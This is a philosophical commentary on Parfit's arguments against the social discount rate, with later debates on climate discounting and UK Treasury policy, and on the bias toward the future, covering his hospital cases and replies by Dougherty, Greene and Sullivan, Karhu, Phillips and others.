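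Parfit's figure is too high. With annual compounding, a 5% discount rate reduces the weight of a death 400 years away by a factor of 1.05⁴⁰⁰, or about 300 million, and the factor does not reach a billion until about 425 years. The mistake does not weaken his objection, because one death next year would still outweigh 250 million deaths in 400 years.

An optimist might expect that someone will have invented a cure for radiation sickness by then, and so think an escape of radiation a billion times less likely to kill. Parfit would accept this as a reason to worry less, if the estimate were right. The estimate concerns how many people will die, not how much each death matters. Predictions also don't always become less reliable at a steady rate over time. Some are more likely to be true of the further future, such as the prediction that a particular building will have fallen down.

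Probability does behave like a discount rate in one case. If humanity has the same small chance of dying out each year, the chance that anyone will be alive to receive a benefit falls by a constant percentage each year. Discounting for this reason is still an allowance for uncertainty, and it justifies a rate no higher than the annual risk of extinction.

**Opportunity costs.** An earlier benefit is sometimes worth more because it can be reinvested. A return on an investment next year, for example, is worth more than the same return in ten years. Parfit replies that many benefits are consumed, not reinvested. If an airport would destroy beautiful countryside, the people who would have enjoyed the view next year could not have invested their enjoyment. Opportunity costs are therefore no reason to count the enjoyment of later visitors for less.

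Harms raise the same problem. Suppose that a policy may cause genetic deformities, and that $100,000 would adequately compensate each victim. If investments earn 5% a year, the government can provide for a victim born in twenty years by setting aside about $38,000 now. Compensating the later victim is cheaper, but his deformity is no less bad. And if the government will not pay, perhaps because nobody could identify the victims, the lower cost is irrelevant. Parfit fears that officials who have built the lower cost into a discount rate will overlook its irrelevance in such cases.

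Parfit finds this argument the hardest of the six to assess, and accepts that a discount rate may be a convenient way to do the calculations. An economist could answer that money spent on saving the countryside might instead have been invested for the same later generations. That is a good reason to compare the two plans, if someone would really make the investment and pass on the proceeds.

If our successors will be richer than we are, an extra pound will benefit them less, and a benefit to them may also matter less morally. Parfit thinks these are good reasons to give their gains less weight, but the reasons depend on people's wealth and would not apply if later people turned out to be poorer.

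The argument from excessive sacrifice is that, without a discount rate, a small benefit lasting far into the future could justify any sacrifice in the present. Parfit replies that we should say outright that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount. A discount rate is a poor substitute for this limit, because it might lead us to prevent a minor catastrophe soon rather than a major one later, even when both would require the same sacrifice from us.

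Finally, people may owe more to their children than to their grandchildren, and more to their grandchildren than to remote descendants. Parfit thinks this might support discounting for kinship, with two restrictions. The weight given to later people's interests should level off above zero, because we owe something even to strangers. And the discount should not apply to grave harms. If a government knew that its nuclear tests would kill several people, it could not justify moving the tests to the Indian Ocean on the ground that the victims would then be foreigners.

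### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build a discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician:

discount rate = pure time preference + (inequality aversion × growth), or r = δ + ηg.

Growth, g, is the yearly rise in consumption per person. Inequality aversion, η, measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people become richer. When η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The product ηg represents the argument that extra consumption will be worth less to our successors because they will be richer, which Parfit can accept where the growth is real. Pure time preference, δ, discounts well-being merely because it comes later. Parfit rejects this term, as did Ramsey, who in 1928 called such discounting ethically indefensible and, like Plato, blamed it on a weak imagination.

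Parfit returned to the subject with the economist Tyler Cowen in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). They ask the reader to imagine learning, at twenty-one, that he must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. A positive discount rate, applied over two thousand years, would make her dessert count for more than his death.

Climate change made the dispute more urgent, because most of the costs of reducing emissions come long before most of the benefits. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* observes that nearly all prominent economic analyses use a discount rate. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set pure time preference at 0.1%, to allow for the chance of extinction. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an American economist, used 1.5% for pure time preference,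 2 for η and about 2% for growth, which gives 5.5%. Stern's rate gives a harm a century from now about a quarter of the weight of the same harm today, and a constant 5.5% gives it less than one two-hundredth.

Only about a third of the gap between the two rates comes from the term that Parfit rejects. The rest comes from η and growth, so someone could accept everything in Appendix F and still reach a rate of 4%. Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about method. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) distinguishes between starting from market prices and starting from ethics. Nordhaus chose his values to fit observed returns on investment, while Stern argued from what we owe to later generations. Market returns partly reflect how impatient people are about their own lives. Parfit's reply to the argument from democracy also applies here, because that impatience does not determine how much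 weight people should give to others.

Specialists remain divided about pure time preference. Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked about 200 experts, mostly economists, for their preferred annual rate in "Discounting Disentangled" (2018). The most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen finds that moral philosophers broadly agree on zero. He suggests that they may have reached this view by neglecting agent-relative reasons, and he defends a version of discounting for kinship against Parfit's two restrictions. On his account, a later person's suffering is no less bad, but the present generation may have weaker reasons to prevent it. This seems the most promising defence of a positive rate, since it does not treat a date as important in itself. It is much more convincing about benefits we might provide than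 about deaths we would cause.

In 1999, Kenneth Arrow used a simple model to support the worry about excessive sacrifice. If investment always earns the same return and δ is zero, the ideal share of income to save is 1/η. If η is 1.5, each generation should save two-thirds of its income, which Arrow thought too much to ask. Parfit's answer, a direct limit on sacrifice, still seems better than pretending that later people matter less, though economists would have to work out where the limit lies.

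British policy has moved some way towards Parfit's view. HM Treasury sets the official discount rate in *The Green Book* (2013), its guide to appraising public spending, and revised the guidance on discounting in October 2026. The previous rate, according to HM Treasury, was 3.5% for the first thirty years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, up to a limit of 125 years. The government has now cut the headline rate to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported, and accepted in full 15 of the 23 recommendations of an independent review.

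That review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), recommended that the discount rate reflect only timing and risk. Officials would account for matters such as the growing scarcity of nature when estimating benefits. For projects that affect later generations, they would also publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people could debate fairness separately. This is close to what Parfit asked for. But Freeman and Groom kept pure time preference at 0.5%, while acknowledging that good evidence about it is scarce. At that rate alone, a death 125 years from now would count for little more than half as much as a death today.

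## Preferring pain to be in the past

A believer in S could stop arguing with Proximus and say it is simply clear that it can matter who will feel a pain, but not when. Parfit tests this claim against the bias toward the future, an attitude that few people regard as a fault. Someone with this bias cares more about an experience if it is still to come than if it is past.

In *My Past or Future Operations*, Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital that performs a safe but very painful operation. He has to cooperate with the surgeon, so he cannot have an anaesthetic, and a drug afterwards removes his memory of the last few hours. He asks a nurse whether he has had the operation yet. She knows the facts about two patients but cannot remember which of them he is. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. While she goes to check, he hopes that he is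 the patient who suffered for ten hours, because he would prefer a life with nine more hours of pain if all the pain were in the past.

The amnesia makes the comparison fair. A person has no memories of a future pain, but believes that it will happen and can imagine how bad it will be. Memories of past pain vary, and some are painful in themselves. Once the drug has removed them, the patient's beliefs about yesterday's pain and today's are of the same kind, differing only in tense and in how long the pain lasts. He will have all his memories during the operation and will lose only those of the operation itself, so memory will still connect that period to the rest of his life. Some writers think that a person need not care about a future period that lacks any such connection. Parfit adds that a dying man has reason for concern if he learns that his death will be painful, though he will never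 remember the pain.

Parfit also gives a version without the drug, for readers who still distrust it. The patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and it is over, or he had two hours and will have one more. Parfit would again prefer the five hours, even though that is more pain in total.

### The dilemma for S

If timing cannot matter, it is irrational to prefer that pain be in the past, or to feel relieved that an ordeal is over. Most people would find that hard to believe. But if a believer in the Self-interest Theory (S) accepts this preference as rational, he has allowed one departure from temporal neutrality, and he must explain why he condemns Proximus for another, the bias towards the near.

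Parfit rejects the obvious explanation for this preference, which is that there is no point in caring about the past because nobody can affect it. He gives the example of a prisoner who knows that he will be tortured later today and can do nothing to prevent it. Although the prisoner cannot affect this future pain either, he dreads it and will be greatly relieved when it has ended.

The believer in S may reply that attitudes are too general to fit every case, and that caring less about the past usually keeps our attention on what we can change. Parfit points out that the bias toward the near has the same defence, since we have less time to prevent pains that are close. The believer in S may then say that only the bias toward the near makes people act against their own interests. Parfit's two main answers are that an attitude can be bad for someone without being irrational, as grief is, and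 that the bias toward the future is bad for us too.

To support this last claim, Parfit imagines a man called Timeless, who is as distressed by a past month of agony as by a future one, and enjoys looking back on pleasures as much as looking forward to them. Timeless would lose the relief of having bad things behind him, but he would not be sad that good things were over. He could also choose which parts of the past to dwell on, since people have to think about likely future harms in order to avoid them but can forget most past ones and keep rehearsing their happy memories. He would gain most at the end of his life, when he would have nothing left to look forward to and could still enjoy looking back on his whole life. Parfit concedes that this would not console people whose pleasure in the future comes from making plans.

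None of this settles whether Timeless is rational. In another hospital case, a nurse tells him the good news that his ten hours of pain were yesterday and not later today, and he is as gloomy as before. He says his ordeal was just as painful and just as much a part of his life. Most people feel that he is making a mistake, but it is difficult to say what the mistake is. Telling him that the pain is "over and done with" only repeats that it is past.

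### Time's passage and the dead mother

One might say that a future pain gets closer until it arrives, while a past pain only recedes. This seems to describe time's passage, the supposed movement of the present into the future, like a spotlight moving along a line of chorus girls. Philosophers disagree about whether time passes in this way. Those who deny it hold that "now" merely picks out the time at which someone is thinking or speaking, just as "here" picks out the place.

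Parfit thinks that if time's passage is an illusion, Timeless cannot be irrational, and a believer in S must claim that everyone else is irrational to feel relief when pain is over. He adds that if time does pass, the believer in S can say that past suffering does not matter, and that future suffering matters equally however distant it is, because all of it will at some point be present. The believer could then criticise both Proximus and Timeless.

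Parfit objects to this second position with a case about someone else's pain. He imagines being an exile whose widowed mother is dying in the country he left. He learns that she faces months of suffering that drugs cannot relieve. A day later he hears that the report had the timing wrong, and that she has already suffered for months and died. If past suffering does not matter, he should feel as if she had died painlessly. But he would be almost as distressed as before, and it is hard to believe that this is irrational. Yet Parfit can recall three days of his own severe pain in 1979 with complete indifference.

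Parfit varies the case to find out what explains the difference. If his mother were alive and free from pain, he would be less distressed, but he would be influenced by her indifference to what she had been through. A month without pain before she died would make little difference to him, so he is not concerned only about how she died. His distress also doesn't depend on the shock of the news, since he would still be saddened if he had known about her suffering at the time.

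A critic could say that Parfit feels sympathy for his mother, which nobody can feel for himself, and that concern in the strict sense should end when the pain does. Parfit replies that his feelings would then change in kind when he learned that her pain was past, but they would not. A believer in S also cannot appeal to time's passage to claim that past pain matters only somewhat less, because being past is not a matter of degree.

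He could allow any attitude to past suffering, from indifference to great distress. Parfit finds no outright inconsistency in this, but thinks it odd for someone so strict about attitudes to the future. Or he could return to full neutrality and explain away our relief when pain is over. We would expect evolution to make animals care most about what they can still affect in their own lives, which would explain why the bias is weaker when we think about other people. Parfit accepts that such an explanation weakens the argument that a widely shared attitude must be justified, but he still thinks we will find it hard to believe that relief is irrational.

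The dilemma is a real problem for S but does not refute it, since a believer in S can accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. It is also a problem for any view that condemns Proximus on the ground that timing cannot matter, including the version of CP that requires equal concern for all the parts of one's life. Parfit thinks that having to choose between two positions is a further weakness for the believer in S. That seems less serious, because people are often right to be confident of a conclusion even when they disagree about the reason for it.

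Parfit later leaned toward neutrality. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said he was inclined to think time's passage a myth, and doubted that the bias toward the future could be justified even if time does pass. He also said that we have no reason to postpone a pain just because it would then be further in the future. He had therefore come to favour a conclusion he had earlier presented as a problem for S, though he did not return to S.

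### Dougherty's two pills

In the hospital cases, the patient can only hope that the pain is in the past. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, constructs a case in which this bias affects what someone does and leaves him worse off. If the bias never affected what people do, it might seem harmless for their preferences to change as time passes.

On Monday, a patient learns that he is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course involves three hours of pain on Thursday. On Wednesday, he will not remember whether he had surgery on Tuesday. He is also risk-averse, meaning that he will always accept some small increase in his expected pain to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes. Dougherty supposes that the patient will accept a one-minute increase to narrow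 the gap by an hour.

On Monday someone offers him a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if he is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if he is on the late one. On Wednesday he can take another pill, which will lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes on the late one. The table shows the pain still ahead of him at each stage, assuming for simplicity that he gives past pain no weight.

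| Pain still to come | Early course | Late course | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the first pill | 5 h | 3 h | 2 h |
| Monday, after the first pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 1 h |
| Wednesday, before the second pill | 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 3 h |
| Wednesday, after the second pill | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 2 h |

Each pill narrows the gap when he takes it, so he takes both. Without them, he would have had one hour of pain on Thursday or three. With them, he has a minute more in either case and has gained nothing. He can foresee this and still not avoid it, because each day he prefers to take that day's pill whatever he does about the other. Dougherty calls such a person a pain pump.

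Dougherty sees four ways to respond. We can deny that being a pain pump is irrational, reject risk aversion, reject the bias towards the future, or reject only the combination of the two. He hesitantly rejects the bias. A later reply, *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, holds that the combination is impermissible. Dougherty had worried that this answer is ad hoc unless someone can explain why two acceptable attitudes should be unacceptable together.

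Dougherty notes that the patient on Monday and the patient on Wednesday are in a prisoner's dilemma. Parfit could therefore also reply, as he does to the charge that P is self-defeating, that on each day the patient does what best fulfils his preferences. Dougherty would answer that the patient endorses his bias throughout and ought to act as a single agent, but P denies that he ought to act as one.

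### Regret and changing exchange rates

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, in *Against Time Bias* (2015), argue that anyone who rejects the bias toward the near should also reject the bias toward the future. One of their arguments assumes that a fully informed person can rationally avoid an option he knows he will regret in favour of one he knows he will never regret. They claim that a future-biased person who does this will plan badly. Jack, who can have a free dinner on any night this week, will put it off until the last night, because after any earlier dinner he would wish it were still to come. Billy, who can have two cookies now or one later, will choose the one later. They conclude that the bias is irrational because it is irrational to plan like this.

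In *Future Bias and Regret*, Bnefsi disputes that the bias leads to such plans. Jack's regret would be temporary, because once the week is over no dinner could still be ahead of him. Bnefsi thinks only lasting regret is worth avoiding in this way. Billy will regret the single cookie too, as soon as he has eaten it, because he could have waited longer. He will regret any option he takes, so he should choose the one he will regret least, which is two cookies.

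The reply about Jack restricts the premise about regret, and Jack loses nothing by delaying anyway. The reply about Billy is stronger. Even if the single cookie has a fixed date, the example still fails unless Billy gives past pleasures no weight at all. If he gives them any weight, he will wish he had had two cookies once both dates have passed.

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, considers exchanges between pleasures or pains and other goods, without relying on an aversion to regret or risk. In his example, Victoria treats five hours of past pain as equivalent to one hour of future pain. She decides that five unpleasant hours clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be a sufficient contribution. When she has finished, those hours count for her as only one, so she seems to owe four more. After those she will owe 3.2, and so on, towards a total of 25 hours. This is absurd,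 but the example assumes that she measures her sacrifice by how much she minds it now. She could be glad that the work is over and still judge that she has given up five hours, as she intended.

Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, accepts that the bias is irrational in cases like these but denies that they support neutrality in every case. On his principle, someone who acts on a valuation of an experience must keep to it afterwards unless he learns something new, but he may change a valuation he has not acted on. Victoria must go on counting her five hours as five because she chose them, while Parfit's patient may hope that his pain is past because he chose nothing. If the patient had chosen a two-hour operation on Thursday over a four-hour one on Tuesday, he should not wish on Wednesday that he had chosen the longer one. But if he then learned that the hospital had operated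 on Tuesday by mistake, he could be relieved.

The principle also deals with the two pills. A patient who takes the first pill because Tuesday's pain matters to him must still give that pain full weight on Wednesday, and the second pill would then widen the gap. Kauppinen's principle may even provide what Parfit thought S lacked, since it seems to rule out Proximus's attitude while permitting relief about the past. Proximus acts on a low valuation of a distant pain, then abandons that valuation when the pain arrives. But the principle assumes that a person's earlier choices constrain his later preferences, which a defender of P will not grant.

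### Bias without time's passage

Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, rejects Parfit's assumption that the bias depends on the nature of time. Suppose that tomorrow you will travel back to 1350 and suffer ten hours of agony on arrival. The agony is in the past by the calendar, but you would dread it as much as any other agony due tomorrow. Karhu concludes that we care about what lies ahead in our own lives, whatever its date, and that the bias must be justified, if at all, by how a person is related to his earlier and later selves.

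Karhu proposes that self-interested concern is stronger towards the future than towards the past. The argument uses a case that David Wiggins devised and Parfit made famous, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Before the operation, the man, Wholly, has reason to care about both of the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, as he would about himself. If such concern were equally strong in both directions, Lefty would have to care about Wholly in the same way. He would then have to share Wholly's concerns, including the concern for Righty, and so mind Righty's coming pain about as much as his own, which Karhu finds absurd. A defender of symmetry could deny that Lefty would take on all of Wholly's concerns, though Karhu thinks it would be surprising if he did not.

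This account explains the case of the dead mother better than time's passage does. Her son's concern for her was never self-interested, so nothing limits it to the future. The account also gives believers in S the combination they want: equal concern for one's whole future, little or none for one's past, and distress about the past suffering of others. But Karhu has to deny that personal identity is the basis of self-interested concern, because identity connects us equally to our past and our future. If the basis is psychological connection instead, the concern may fade as the connections weaken over the years, as Parfit argues in Part Three. A believer in S would then escape the dilemma but lose his reason for equal concern about the distant future.

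Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, rejects an assumption all these writers share, that the preference is either rational or irrational. Phillips argues that a person can assess a preference between a past holiday and a future one only if she can represent both adequately. She must represent the past holiday as past, or the preference is not future-biased. She must also imagine it from the inside to judge how enjoyable it was, and that means imagining it as present. Nobody can represent one experience as both past and present, so nobody can properly assess the preference. If Phillips is right, philosophers can condemn the bias toward the near without having to defend the bias toward the future.

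The weak point is the claim that a single representation must capture both what the pain is like and that it is past. Parfit's patient can imagine what ten hours of surgery would be like and separately believe that, if he had the surgery, it is over. That seems enough for him to know what he is hoping for.

### How common is the preference?

Parfit expected most people to share his preference in the hospital case. Karhu cites several experiments in which people tended to prefer past pain to future pain, even when the past pain was longer or more unpleasant.

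Greene and colleagues (2021) investigated whether the bias persists when the amounts are unequal and whether it applies only to people's own experiences. They found a difference between good and bad events. As Phillips summarises this group's work, participants tended to prefer ten bad experiences in the past to one in the future, but most did not prefer one favourite meal in the future to ten in the past. The passage of time could not explain this difference, since it would affect pleasures and pains alike. Memory might explain some of it. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the bias as relatively uncontroversial for purely hedonic experiences, but a favourite meal may be more than that, because people enjoy looking back on it. Unless an experiment excludes memories, as Parfit does by imagining amnesia, someone who chooses ten past meals may partly be choosing to remember them.

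Greene and colleagues also failed to find the expected contrast between people's own experiences and those of others, since their participants wanted another person's pains to be in the past as well. An earlier experiment by Eugene Caruso and colleagues (2008) had found that most people were neutral about whether a stranger's experiences were past or future. Karhu reports that the results may differ because Greene's group described the other person in detail, so participants may have identified with him and adopted his preferences. These results do not overturn Parfit's example. A living person can want his pain to be over, and Parfit made the mother dead to exclude the influence of such a wish.

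The preference does not depend entirely on believing that we can't control the past. In another experiment that Karhu cites, people who believed they could affect their past pain were still future-biased, though less so. The remaining bias fits Parfit's example of the prisoner, and the reduction gives some support to the view that the bias comes from our lack of control over the past.

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, points out that the prevalence of a bias does not immediately show whether it is rational, because people can share a mistake. He adds that we might still presume that widely shared attitudes are rational, and that experiments can give us more or less reason to trust intuitions. This matters for Parfit's dilemma, which depends on what people find hard to believe. Anyone who does not share his preference in the hospital case may find it easier to believe that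 relief is irrational, and for them S has less to explain.
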